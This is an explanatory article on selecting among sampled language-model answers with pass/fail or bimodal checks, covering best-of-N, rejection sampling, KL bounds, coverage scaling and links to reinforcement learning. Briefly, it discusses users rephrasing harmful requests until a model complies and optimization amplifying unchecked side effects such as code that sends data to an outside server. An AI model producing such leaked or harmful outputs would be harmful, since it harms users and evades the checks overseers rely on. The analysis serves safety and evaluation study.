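# Selecting among sampled AI answers with a pass/fail, sparse or two-peaked signal

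## Sampling several answers and keeping one

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from probabilities it has learned. The same prompt therefore yields different answers on different runs, some better than others. Sampling with selection exploits that variation by drawing several answers to one prompt, checking them and returning one. This leaves the model unchanged but requires extra computation when the model is used, which researchers call test-time or inference-time compute.

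The model that writes the answers is the *generator*, and each complete answer is a *candidate*. A *check* is anything that returns pass or fail on a candidate. Many papers call this a "verifier", a term they often also use for a scoring model.

### Three procedures

Suppose a generator is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. The answer is 47: 33 multiples of 3, plus 20 multiples of 5, minus the 6 multiples of 15 counted twice. The generator produces four candidates in this order: 53, from not subtracting the overlap; 47, from the calculation above; 46, from miscounting the multiples of 3; and 47 again, from listing all the numbers.

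*Best-of-N* draws N candidate answers to a prompt, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. If a scoring model gives four candidates 0.6, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, best-of-4 returns the second. If the score is only pass or fail, and the second and fourth pass, it returns one of those two at random. If all four fail, it still returns one of them. A designer who prefers no answer to a failed one has to add a rule for that.

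*Rejection sampling* draws candidate answers to a prompt one at a time and returns the first that passes a check. In the example, it discards 53 and stops at the second draw. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *ROC-n-reroll* that the designer controls the number of draws only indirectly, through the strictness of the check, and that drawing candidates one at a time is hard to run in parallel. The procedure also doesn't stop by itself when nothing passes, so a working system needs a cap on the draws and a fallback answer. The name comes from computational statistics. It causes confusion because this selection procedure involves no training, but the same name is also used for a training method. In that method, which Lambert describes in the chapter *Rejection Sampling* of his textbook on training from human feedback, developers keep the best-scoring answers and train the model further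 on them.

*Search guided by a check* takes a prompt and some way of judging unfinished answers, and returns one complete answer. In the example, the generator might write "33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5" and propose two continuations, one that adds the numbers and stops and one that goes on to subtract the overlap. The search drops the first continuation and spends its remaining draws on the second. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes search from best-of-N and rejection sampling because search uses scores on unfinished answers to decide which of them to extend, while in the other two no candidate's score affects another candidate still in progress. Many practical systems search first and then choose among the answers that the search completes.

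The idea is several years old. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each grade-school math problem from GPT-3 family models and returned the one that a second, specially trained model ranked highest. This improved performance about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size would have. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) gives AlphaCode as an early example for code. AlphaCode sampled many programs, filtered them by their behavior and grouped those that remained into a small set to submit. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) applied rejection sampling to safety. A small story generator proposed the next sentence, and a classifier rejected any that seemed to describe a character being injured. According to Lambert, best-of-N and related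 methods are now often used in the "Pro" tiers of chat products.

### What drives the selection

An answer key compares a candidate's final answer with a stored one. It is mostly a tool for experiments and training, because anyone who has the key already has the answer. It also doesn't check the reasoning, and Cobbe and colleagues warned that some solutions count as correct because they reach the right number by flawed reasoning. Unit tests run a candidate program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones, so a program that fails only on other inputs passes. A proof checker accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) treats the checker as an oracle, meaning that it never passes a wrong proof. It may still reject a correct one, for instance by running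 out of time, but another sample can usually make up for that.

Many requirements have no such mechanical test. For these, a designer can write the requirement down and have a language model judge whether a candidate meets it. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, breaks each requirement into small criteria, has a judge model answer yes or no on each, and counts an attempt as correct only if every criterion is met. Rupawalla (2026) used both kinds of check in *Bank-World*, a benchmark of 50 simulated banking tasks. Programs inspected the recorded transactions, and GPT-6.1 Sol judged the written criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 graded the same 800 single-turn attempts and agreed with Sol on 97.0% of the criteria that needed a model's judgment. However, two judges can share a mistake, and Rupawalla treats agreement as evidence of consistency, not correctness.

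A safety classifier returns a probability, which becomes a pass/fail check once somebody sets a threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) presents ResponseGuard, a two-billion-parameter classifier built for assistants that handle images. It reads the request and the response and returns the probability that the response is harmful. If the probability reaches the threshold, the system stops the answer. Moving the threshold makes the check more lenient or stricter without changing the classifier.

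Unlike all of these, a reward model returns a *graded score*, a real number. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines it so that higher values mean preferable responses to the same prompt. A graded score can order two candidates that would both pass a check. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that how well best-of-N works with such a score depends on whether right or wrong answers occupy the very top of the range. Some graded scores distinguish candidates more finely than others. In the comparisons of research ideas in *IdeaReward* (2026), reward models with decimal outputs seldom gave two ideas the same score, while language models limited to whole-number ratings often did so in more than 40 to 60% of pairs. Because of such ties, selecting by a rating from 1 to 10 can leave much of the choice to chance.

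### Binary, sparse and bimodal

A *binary signal* has two values, pass and fail. A *sparse signal* is zero for nearly all candidates, or arrives only when an answer is complete. A signal can be both binary and sparse. Hard math problems can produce the first kind of sparse signal. In *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), the model solved some hard problems only a few percent of the time, and at that rate a batch of sixteen draws contains a success less than half the time. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair software whose faults show on the screen, has the second kind. Its proposed training reward is one for a repair that passes every requirement and zero for anything else, and it arrives only at the end, even though a single repair can take dozens of steps.

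A *bimodal score* is numerical but piles up at two extremes, so it behaves almost like pass/fail. Moving the threshold between those extremes changes little. Na, by contrast, gave ResponseGuard a final stage that keeps the score smooth, so its probabilities can also fall between the extremes. A scoring rule can produce the pile-up by itself. Bank-World awards partial credit, but one failed mandatory requirement sets the whole reward to zero. Of Claude Opus 5.5's 200 single-turn attempts, 112 earned nothing, 84 earned full marks and 4 landed in between. Those counts pool 25 tasks, so they do not show how scores are spread within any one task.

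People also use "bimodal" in another sense, to describe success rates across prompts when many lie near 0 or near 1. Imagine ten prompts with ten candidates each and 50 correct candidates in all. If every prompt has five correct and five wrong candidates, a perfect check can find a correct answer for all ten prompts, while a random pick would be right only half the time. If five prompts have ten correct candidates and the other five have none, the same check does no better than a random pick, because each prompt's candidates are either all correct or all wrong. The candidate scores, pooled over prompts, are identical in the two cases.

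Real sets of tasks fall between these extremes. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) reports a model's results, before further training, from repeated attempts at 93 hard problems in operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. The table lists these alongside current models' results on banking tasks and computer game repairs.

| Generator and tasks | Attempts per task | Tasks solved in no attempt | In some | In every attempt |
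|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 29 game repairs (*CUA-SWE*) | 3 | 11 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, 25 multi-turn banking tasks (Rupawalla) | 8 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Grok 4.7, the same 25 banking tasks (Rupawalla) | 8 | 3 | 22 | 0 |
| Base model, 93 planning problems (*SLAI T-Rex-V2*) | 8 | 50 | 32 | 11 |

GPT-6 Astra's results cluster at the extremes and Grok 4.7's do not, so the pattern depends on both the generator and the tasks. This clustering also makes averages misleading. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, older open model, solves MATH benchmark problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 96% of the problems. With the measured success rates for each problem, the figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

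Success rates near zero are also hard to measure. A generator that answers a prompt correctly 31% of the time will still give eight wrong answers in a row about once in twenty tries, so a score of 0 out of 8 does not show that it can never solve the prompt. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 218 prompts that at least one training run had marked as yielding no correct answer. With 128 fresh samples per prompt, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, solved 116 of them at least once.

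### What the check reports and what is true

The system that selects an answer sees only whether a candidate passes, which is separate from whether it is good. A pass/fail judgment can be wrong even when the classifier making it is confident. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counts cases in which a safety classifier was wrong while more than 90% sure, and finds that some of the most accurate classifiers, including Qwen3Guard, did poorly on this measure. Four quantities distinguish whether a candidate is good from whether it passes. Dorner and colleagues and Iyengar use the same quantities with different symbols.

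- The *base rate*, p, is the probability that one candidate for a given prompt is truly good, meaning correct or safe.
- The *true pass rate*, t, is the probability that the check passes a good candidate.
- The *false pass rate*, f, is the probability that the check passes a bad candidate.
- The *acceptance rate*, s, is the probability that the check passes a candidate of either kind: s = tp + f(1 − p).

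Suppose a generator is right one time in ten on some math problem, and a check passes 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 candidates one would then expect:

| | Check passes | Check fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly good | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Truly bad | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Here p = 0.10, t = 90/100 = 0.90, f = 45/900 = 0.05 and s = 135/1,000 = 0.135. The check stops 95% of the wrong answers, but a third of the answers that pass are still wrong because 900 of the 1,000 candidates were wrong. Someone who only watches the check run sees just the bottom row. To measure t and f, someone has to determine which candidates in a sample are right by other means, such as a longer set of tests or human review. The values hold for one generator on one prompt and may not carry over to another.

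### Finding good answers and keeping out bad ones

The same check can also be applied to a generator that answers ordinary requests and gives safe replies 98% of the time, so p = 0.98. The rate was similar for Ziegler and colleagues' story generator, where 2.4% of the examples in the ordinary test set contained an injury. Of 1,000 candidates, 980 are safe and 20 are not. The check passes 882 of the safe ones and 1 of the unsafe ones. It rejects the other 117, of which 98 are safe.

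In math, good answers are often rare, but one is enough if the system can find it, so the number of draws matters a great deal. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), a small open model, R1-1.5B, got short additions in base 7 right 8% of the time on the first attempt, but 98% of the problems had at least one right answer among 32 attempts. On longer multiplications in base 7, it had no right answers after 32 attempts, so no check could have selected one.

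In safety, the rare answer is often the bad one, and the system has to keep it out. The first draw is usually fine, so extra draws add little, and the harm comes from the occasional bad candidate that passes. That harm accumulates with use: if one in 883 passing answers is bad, a service that returns 10,000 of them will have let through about 11 bad ones. *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) uses one framework for rare outcomes to hope for, such as solving a Millennium Prize problem, and rare outcomes to avoid, such as a cyberattack on a nation's infrastructure. Repeated attempts raise the chance of seeing either. A user who keeps rephrasing a harmful request until the model complies is also searching for a rare answer, in this case one the system is supposed to keep out.

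The division is a tendency with many exceptions. On the easy prompts of *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon scored above 93% on a measure that requires four successes in a row, so wrong answers are rare there. A hostile prompt can make safe answers rare. The base rate does determine how many usable answers remain after a strict check. A check that rejects half of all safe answers still passes about half of the draws when p = 0.98, but rejecting half of the right answers when p = 0.10 leaves only one usable candidate in twenty.

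## Best-of-N and rejection sampling when the check never errs

An exact check passes every good candidate and no bad one, so t = 1, f = 0 and the acceptance rate s equals the base rate p. A proof checker comes close to this, and so does an answer key when only the final answer matters. Most real checks also pass some bad candidates, which limits accuracy no matter how many candidates are drawn. The exact case comes first because nearly all of its results have short formulas.

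The formulas also assume that the draws for a prompt are independent and that each succeeds with the same probability p. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, tested this on released logs of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small and now old open model. The model answered 500 math problems 256 times each in five separate sessions. A problem's success rate varied between sessions by little more than chance would produce. They estimated the correlation due to the session at about 0.0007, where 0 would mean fully independent draws. The value of p depends on the sampling settings, so the formulas hold for one fixed configuration of the generator.

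### Draws needed for one prompt

All N draws fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so best-of-N returns a good answer with probability

q = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

The Nth draw matters only if the N − 1 before it have all failed. It therefore adds p(1 − p)^(N−1) to q, and each further draw adds less than the last. Solving for N gives the number of draws needed to succeed with a chosen probability c:

N ≥ log(1 − c) / log(1 − p).

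For small p, this comes to about 3/p draws for 95% and 4.6/p for 99%.

Rejection sampling has no fixed N. Let E be the average number of draws it makes. It always makes a first draw, and with probability 1 − p that draw fails and the procedure starts over. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

| Base rate p | Average draws, rejection sampling | N for 50% success | N for 95% | N for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
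| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of draws has a long tail that the average doesn't show. At p = 0.1, rejection sampling finishes within seven draws more than half the time, but about one run in twenty needs more than 28.

If rejection sampling is capped at N draws, it makes the kth draw only if the first k − 1 have failed, so the average number of draws is 1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(N−1), or q/p. At p = 0.1 and a cap of 29, that is 9.5 draws. Best-of-29 always makes 29 draws and succeeds exactly as often. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that, for the same average number of draws, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N under fairly weak conditions on the check. With an exact check and p = 0.5, uncapped rejection sampling is certain to succeed and takes two draws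 on average, while best-of-2 succeeds 75% of the time.

### What selection does to each answer

A prompt usually has many possible answers, and several may pass. The generator produces the answer y with probability g(y) in one draw.

Best-of-N returns a given passing answer y with probability g(y) × q/p. With probability q, at least one of the N candidates passes, and best-of-N then returns one of the passing candidates at random. Because the check gives all passing answers the same score, the returned answer is y with probability g(y)/p, which is the generator's probability of producing y given that its answer passes.

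Best-of-N returns a failing answer only if all N candidates fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^N. The returned answer is then a random failing one, so it is a particular failing answer y with probability g(y)/(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives the overall probability of returning y, which is g(y) × (1 − p)^(N−1).

Best-of-N thus multiplies the probability of every passing answer by q/p and the probability of every failing answer by (1 − p)^(N−1). Suppose the generator counts the multiples of 3 or 5 up to 100. It gets the right count by subtracting the overlap 30% of the time and by listing the numbers 10% of the time, and it gets the count wrong the other 60%, so p = 0.4. With four draws, q is 0.870. The first method rises to 65.3% and the second to 21.8%, which keeps their ratio at three to one, and wrong answers fall to 13.0%.

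Rejection sampling with a cap of N gives the same distribution as best-of-N, provided it returns one of the failed candidates when nothing passes. This is because the first passing candidate has the same distribution as a randomly chosen passing one. As N grows, the probability of returning a failing answer goes to zero, and the probability of returning each passing answer y approaches g(y)/p, which is the generator's distribution with the failures removed.

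### How far the answers move

The KL divergence is the usual measure of how much a selection method has changed the generator's behavior, apart from how much better the answers score. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability after selection to its probability before, averaged over the answers that selection returns. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the measure is of interest because a small divergence implies that selection has largely preserved the generator's capabilities.

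With a pass/fail check the calculation is short, because the ratio has only two values. It is q/p for every passing answer, and selection returns one of those with probability q. For every failing answer it is (1 − p)^(N−1), which equals (1 − q)/(1 − p). The divergence is therefore

KL = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The divergence rises with N. As N grows, q tends to 1, the second term tends to 0, and the divergence approaches log(1/p), which it never exceeds. Rejection sampling with no limit on the number of draws has a divergence of exactly log(1/p). If half the candidates pass, the divergence is at most log 2, about 0.693 nats, however many are drawn.

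Many papers have used a different formula for best-of-N, log N − (N − 1)/N, which grows without limit as N increases and does not depend on p. It is derived for a graded score without ties, by replacing each candidate's score with its percentile u among all the generator's answers. One draw gives a uniform u between 0 and 1, and the highest of N draws has density N u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density gives log N − (N − 1)/N. Beirami and colleagues prove that this is only an upper bound on the true KL divergence. In their derivation, each possible answer occupies a stretch of the percentile scale as wide as its probability. The selected answer depends only on which stretch contains the highest u, so the position within the stretch can be discarded. Discarding it can reduce a KL divergence but never increase it.

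They illustrate the gap with a generator that has only two possible outputs, 0 and 1, each with probability one half, where 1 is better. With two draws, q = 0.75 and the divergence is 0.75 log 1.5 + 0.25 log 0.5, or about 0.131 nats. The usual formula gives log 2 − 1/2, or about 0.193. A pass/fail check reduces every generator to a two-outcome case like this one, however many different texts it can write, because the KL expression above contains only p and q.

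| Draws N | True KL, p = 0.5 | True KL, p = 0.1 | True KL, p = 0.01 | log N − (N − 1)/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.037 | 0.004 | 0.193 |
| 10 | 0.685 | 0.890 | 0.134 | 1.403 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 2.302 | 2.266 | 3.615 |
| 1,000 | 0.693 | 2.303 | 4.604 | 5.909 |
| Cap, log(1/p) | 0.693 | 2.303 | 4.605 | none |

The formula overstates the divergence both when passes are common and when they are rare. When passes are common, it keeps rising with the number of draws long after there are almost no failing answers left to remove. When passes are rare, it is too high even with few draws. At p = 0.01 and ten draws, there is about a 90% chance that all ten candidates fail, so selection usually changes nothing, and the formula overstates the divergence about tenfold.

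Beirami and colleagues show that if the score has no ties and no single answer has probability above δ, the formula's error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ. This bound is small for long free-form answers to an open question when N is moderate. Short factual prompts can have one very likely answer, and when Gemma 9B IT, a mid-sized older open model, answers "What is the capital of France?", the formula is already loose at around 20 draws. A pass/fail check violates the no-ties condition however varied the texts are. As Beirami and colleagues point out, published comparisons that plot improvement against the formula therefore make best-of-N seem to change a model's output more than it does.

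Since p is usually unknown, the cap has to be estimated. For rejection sampling, Beirami and colleagues found an estimate that uses only the number of draws M in each run, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M − 1). A run that passes on the first draw contributes 0, and one that passes on the fourth contributes 1.83. The term 1/k enters the sum whenever the first k draws fail, which has probability (1 − p)^k, so the average over runs is the sum of (1 − p)^k/k over all k, which is the series for log(1/p).

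### A limit on unmeasured side effects

Best-of-N multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, q/p, which limits how much more common an untested property can become. Suppose the check tests only correctness, and some of a generator's correct programs also send data to an outside server. Best-of-N can make programs that send data at most q/p times as common, and it reaches that limit only if all of them pass, because it lowers the probability of any that fail. Since q cannot exceed 1, q/p cannot exceed 1/p. At p = 0.1, q/p is 1.9 for two draws, 6.5 for ten and about 10 for a hundred or a million.

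A graded score offers a weaker guarantee than an exact pass/fail check. An answer can be selected only if it appears among the N candidates, and the chance of that is at most N times its original probability. This bound follows from the exact best-of-N probabilities that Beirami and colleagues derive, and a score can come very close to it. Suppose one answer in 10,000 has the side effect, and the score ranks those answers above all others. With 1,000 draws, selection returns one of them 9.5% of the time, 952 times the original rate. This multiple keeps rising with N until the side effect is nearly certain. An exact pass/fail check with p = 0.1 would have limited the rate to at most one answer in 1,000.

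*Embedded Agency*, a 2019 essay on the theory of agents, discusses quantilization, which means choosing at random among the options that are good enough instead of taking the best one. It compares this to picking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely fine, whereas hard optimization might end up with only bad apples to choose from. Rejection sampling on a pass/fail check applies the same idea by choosing at random among the candidates that pass.

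*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is skeptical of weaker optimization as a safety measure because it reduces performance too much across the board. This objection is weak for formal proofs, since a checked proof is correct and there may be nothing further to gain. It is stronger where passing answers differ in quality, because choosing the best of them requires a graded score, which can bring the larger factor back.

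The bound has two limits even when the check is exact. First, it is relative to the generator, so a side effect that is already common can become very common. *Embedded Agency* raises the same difficulty when it asks where a trusted starting distribution would come from. Second, a bound of 1/p is reassuring only when p is not small. If the generator solves a prompt once in 10,000 draws, the bound allows a side effect to become up to 10,000 times as likely.

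### The link to reinforcement learning

Selection leaves the generator as it is. Reinforcement learning changes it, by making answers that earned a high reward more likely in future. A standard version subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the original model. It looks for the distribution with the highest value of

average reward − λ × KL divergence from the generator,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty, or regularization. The best distribution for this objective has a known form, in which each answer's probability is proportional to g(y) times e^(reward/λ). With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, every passing answer gets the same extra weight, e^(1/λ), and the failing answers get none. After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, a passing answer has probability

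g(y) e^(1/λ) / (p e^(1/λ) + 1 − p).

As λ approaches zero, e^(1/λ) dominates the other terms, so the probability of a passing answer y tends to g(y)/p and that of a failing answer tends to zero. This limit is the rejection-sampling distribution. Dorner and colleagues prove the convergence and offer it as a reason why training a model to imitate its own accepted answers had proved competitive with reinforcement learning on the same reward.

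The correspondence also holds before the limit. Best-of-N with an exact check multiplies the probabilities of all passing answers by one factor and those of all failing answers by another. The reinforcement-learning optimum has the same form, and any distribution of this form is fully determined by its total probability of passing, q. Best-of-N therefore coincides with the optimum at the λ for which q/(1 − q) = e^(1/λ) × p/(1 − p). In the two-outcome example, two draws raise the odds of a pass from 1 to 3, so λ = 1/log 3, about 0.91. No other method can reach the same q with a smaller KL divergence.

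The penalty singles out this solution. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that without the penalty, all distributions that always pass score equally well on the objective. A model that repeats one memorized correct answer earns the same perfect reward as a model that keeps the full variety of correct answers. Of these distributions, the rejection-sampling distribution is the closest to the generator. This is because the divergence of any always-passing distribution h from the generator is log(1/p) plus the divergence of h from the rejection-sampling distribution, and the second term is zero only when the two are identical.

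Actual training may not get there. A neural network can represent only some distributions, and it never gives failing answers a probability of exactly zero. Dymetman argues that lowering λ then favors models that pass very often by concentrating on a handful of answers. In his toy case with five answers, the generator gives the three valid ones probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, so rejection sampling would produce them 20%, 44% and 36% of the time. One candidate model keeps those proportions and passes 93% of the time. Another produces the third answer 88% of the time and passes 98% of the time. The first model scores better on the objective while λ is large, but by the objective's formula the second scores better once λ falls below about 0.064, because the five-point gain in pass rate then outweighs the lost variety.

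Measurements on small open models show a loss that fits this account. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on pass/fail rewards, allowing each model up to thousands of attempts per question. ProRL-1.5B-v2, a trained 1.5-billion-parameter model, solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but never solved 175 that the starting model solved at least once. On a leg-counting task, an earlier version of the trained model got 28% right on the first attempt, against 4% for the starting model. With 1,024 attempts per question, the trained model solved 30% and the starting model 40%. On a hard graph-coloring task, by contrast, training raised first-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, and both models reached 100% within 2,048 attempts.

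An ideal rejection-sampling distribution would lose no solvable questions, because its first draw passes whenever p is above zero. The losses therefore arise because real training falls short of that ideal. Wu and colleagues do not isolate the cause, but poor generalization could explain some of the shortfall, since the training and test questions differ. Some training methods can avoid the loss. With the same starting model and dataset, ordinary training on worked solutions maintained or increased the number of questions solved within 256 attempts on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four.

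Another response is to change the objective. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes p, averaged over prompts. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method, MaxRL, that maximizes log p instead. A small improvement in p then counts 1/p times as much, so a prompt that the model solves once in a hundred draws has a hundred times the weight of one that it always solves. Since log(1/p) is the sum of (1 − p)^k/k, as above, the gradient of log p is a weighted sum of the gradients of success within one draw, two draws, three draws and so on, with weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Raising log p also means lowering log(1/p), the divergence that rejection sampling would produce on that prompt.

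### Averaging over many prompts

Across a set of prompts, coverage is the average of q, or the expected share of prompts with at least one good candidate among N. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured it on math, formal proofs and programming, with up to 10,000 draws per problem. The models were open and are now old, and many were small. Gemma-2B's coverage of competitive programming problems rose from 0.02% with one draw to 7.1% with 10,000. The tiny Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH benchmark problems. On SWE-bench Lite, where the task is to fix real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% to 56% with 250 attempts.

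Brown and colleagues estimate such a curve with a standard method that counts subsets. If C of a problem's n recorded draws are correct, the estimate for k draws is the share of all possible groups of k that contain at least one correct draw. With one correct draw out of four, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so the estimate for two draws is 50%. Estimating p as the share of correct draws and putting it into the formula for q is simpler, but gives values that are too low on average. In this example, it gives 44%.

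The measured coverage curves rise slowly over several orders of magnitude of N. In most cases the negative logarithm of coverage falls roughly as a power of N, though some curves, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct's on formal proofs, fit that description poorly. Once coverage is high, its negative logarithm nearly equals the share of problems still unsolved, so that share shrinks roughly as N^(−a) for some constant a.

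For a single prompt, the probability of failure is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially, but the average over many prompts falls more slowly. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed on 128 MATH problems that each problem improves exponentially, and traced the slow average to differences in difficulty. After N draws, the problems that remain unsolved are mostly those with p below about 1/N, so the average improves at a rate that depends on how many such problems there are. If the share of problems with p below x is proportional to x^a for small x, the unsolved share is roughly proportional to N^(−a). The same mechanism applies when repeated draws expose rare unsafe outputs.

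A beta distribution makes the argument exact. It is a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1, with density

p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1) / B(a, b),

where B(a, b), the beta function, is the constant that makes the total equal 1. A small a piles problems up near p = 0, and a small b piles them up near p = 1. To find the expected unsolved share, multiply (1 − p)^N by this density and integrate over p. The extra factor just turns the exponent b − 1 into b + N − 1, so the result is B(a, b + N)/B(a, b). Written with the gamma function Γ, which extends the factorial to fractions, this is

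[Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] × [Γ(b + N)/Γ(a + b + N)].

For large N the second bracket is approximately N^(−a), so the unsolved share is approximately Γ(a + b)/Γ(b) × N^(−a), a power law with exponent a. The parameter b, which governs the easy problems, affects only the constant in front. Bay and Yearick give the full derivation. With a = b = 1, every value of p is equally common and the unsolved share is exactly 1/(N + 1), so reducing it to 1% takes 99 draws. If every problem had p = 0.5 instead, with the same average, seven draws would be enough.

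Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law with exponent a appears if the density of p behaves like p^(a−1) near zero, whatever its shape elsewhere, so p need not follow a beta distribution. The converse holds under mild conditions. If no problem in the set has p below some positive floor, the average eventually improves exponentially too.

### The cost of uneven difficulty

Iyengar found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 61% coverage on MATH at ten draws, whereas it would have reached 96% if the problems were equally difficult. Yet few of the 44 problems that the model almost never solves are out of its reach. Brown and colleagues measured 98.44% coverage for this model at 10,000 draws, which means it produced at least one correct final answer for 126 of the 128 problems.

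The beta distribution reproduces most of this curve from two numbers. Bay and Yearick report an average success rate of 0.27 and a correlation of 0.48 between the results of two draws on the same randomly picked problem. In a beta distribution, the average is a/(a + b) and the correlation is 1/(a + b + 1), which gives a of about 0.29 and b of about 0.79. Both are below 1, so the distribution is high at the two ends and low in the middle.

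| Draws | Coverage if all problems were equally hard | Coverage from the matched beta distribution | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 10 | 96% | 59% | 61% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 79% | 83% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 94% | 98% |

The beta distribution's prediction is close at ten draws but a few points too low with more draws, which suggests that this benchmark has fewer extremely hard problems than the distribution implies. With an exponent of 0.29, each halving of the unsolved share takes about eleven times as many draws.

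Bay and Yearick show that assuming equal difficulty can overstate coverage but never understate it, however difficulty varies. The chance that all N draws fail, (1 − p)^N, is convex in p, so its average over unequal problems is at least as large as its value at the average p. For example, take two problems and two draws each. If p is 0.5 for both problems, expected coverage is 75%. If p is 1 for one and 0 for the other, expected coverage is 50%, and more draws will not raise it.

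When difficulty is uneven, rejection sampling can need an infinite number of draws on average. One prompt takes 1/p draws on average, so a set of prompts takes the average of 1/p. If p follows a beta distribution with a at or below 1, that average is infinite, even though every prompt would eventually succeed. A few nearly impossible prompts use up the whole budget, so in practice the number of draws must be capped. With a cap, rejection sampling still uses fewer draws than best-of-N. If all values of p are equally common, rejection sampling with a cap of 100 makes about 5.2 draws per prompt, against 100 for best-of-100, and covers the same 99% of prompts. For the distribution matched to MATH, it makes about 30.

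Coverage at large N depends on the hardest prompts, so forecasting it means estimating success rates too small to observe directly. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the success rates, choosing it so that the right share of problems falls below the smallest rate the sample can measure. On synthetic data, this estimated the power-law exponent with about a tenth of the error of fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the coverage curve. The advantage is less clear on real data. When Iyengar used 32 draws per problem to predict coverage at up to 8,192 draws on math and programming tasks, a directly fitted power law missed by 2.6 percentage points on average and a beta distribution by 3.3.

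A beta distribution gives no weight to p = 0, but a generator may never be able to solve some prompts, and these limit coverage however many samples are drawn. The Pythia models solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 draws each. Even that many failures show only that p for any one problem is below about 0.0003, at 95% confidence. Iyengar treated each of 175 submitted software-repair systems as one attempt at 500 real faults. For 26 of the faults, no system produced a fix. The beta distribution's forecasts were off by 3.8 points on average because it allowed for too few unsolvable cases. A more flexible distribution that allowed p = 0 reduced the error to 2.2 points.

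## How errors in the check limit the selected answer

With an exact check, enough draws will produce a right answer to any prompt the generator can solve. This is no longer guaranteed once the check passes some wrong answers, because the proportion of wrong answers among the passing candidates stays the same with further draws.

This section uses the earlier example of a check that passes 90% of good candidates (t = 0.9) and 5% of bad ones (f = 0.05). The formulas again assume that draws for one prompt are independent. Iyengar warns that near-duplicate answers break this assumption and may bias predictions, especially when N is large.

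### The success formula

Suppose a system draws N candidates, discards those that fail the check and returns one of the rest at random. If none pass, it returns no answer (*abstention*), which counts here as a failure.

At least one candidate passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. A candidate is both good and passing with probability tp, and it passes with probability s, so a passing candidate is good with probability tp/s. That probability is the same however many other candidates pass, so the two multiply:

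success = (tp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Iyengar reads this formula as the chance that at least one answer passes, times the share of passing answers that are good. As with an exact check, the same formula holds for rejection sampling with at most N draws.

Only the second factor depends on N, and it can't exceed 1. Success therefore never exceeds tp/s, the *precision ceiling*.

| Base rate p | Success, 1 draw | 10 draws | 100 draws | Precision ceiling | Exact check, 100 draws |
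|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 94.6% | 94.7% | 94.7% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 75.0% | 81.8% | 81.8% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 51.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.9% | 7.0% | 15.3% | 15.4% | 63.4% |
| 0.99 | 89.1% | 99.94% | 99.94% | 99.94% | over 99.9% |

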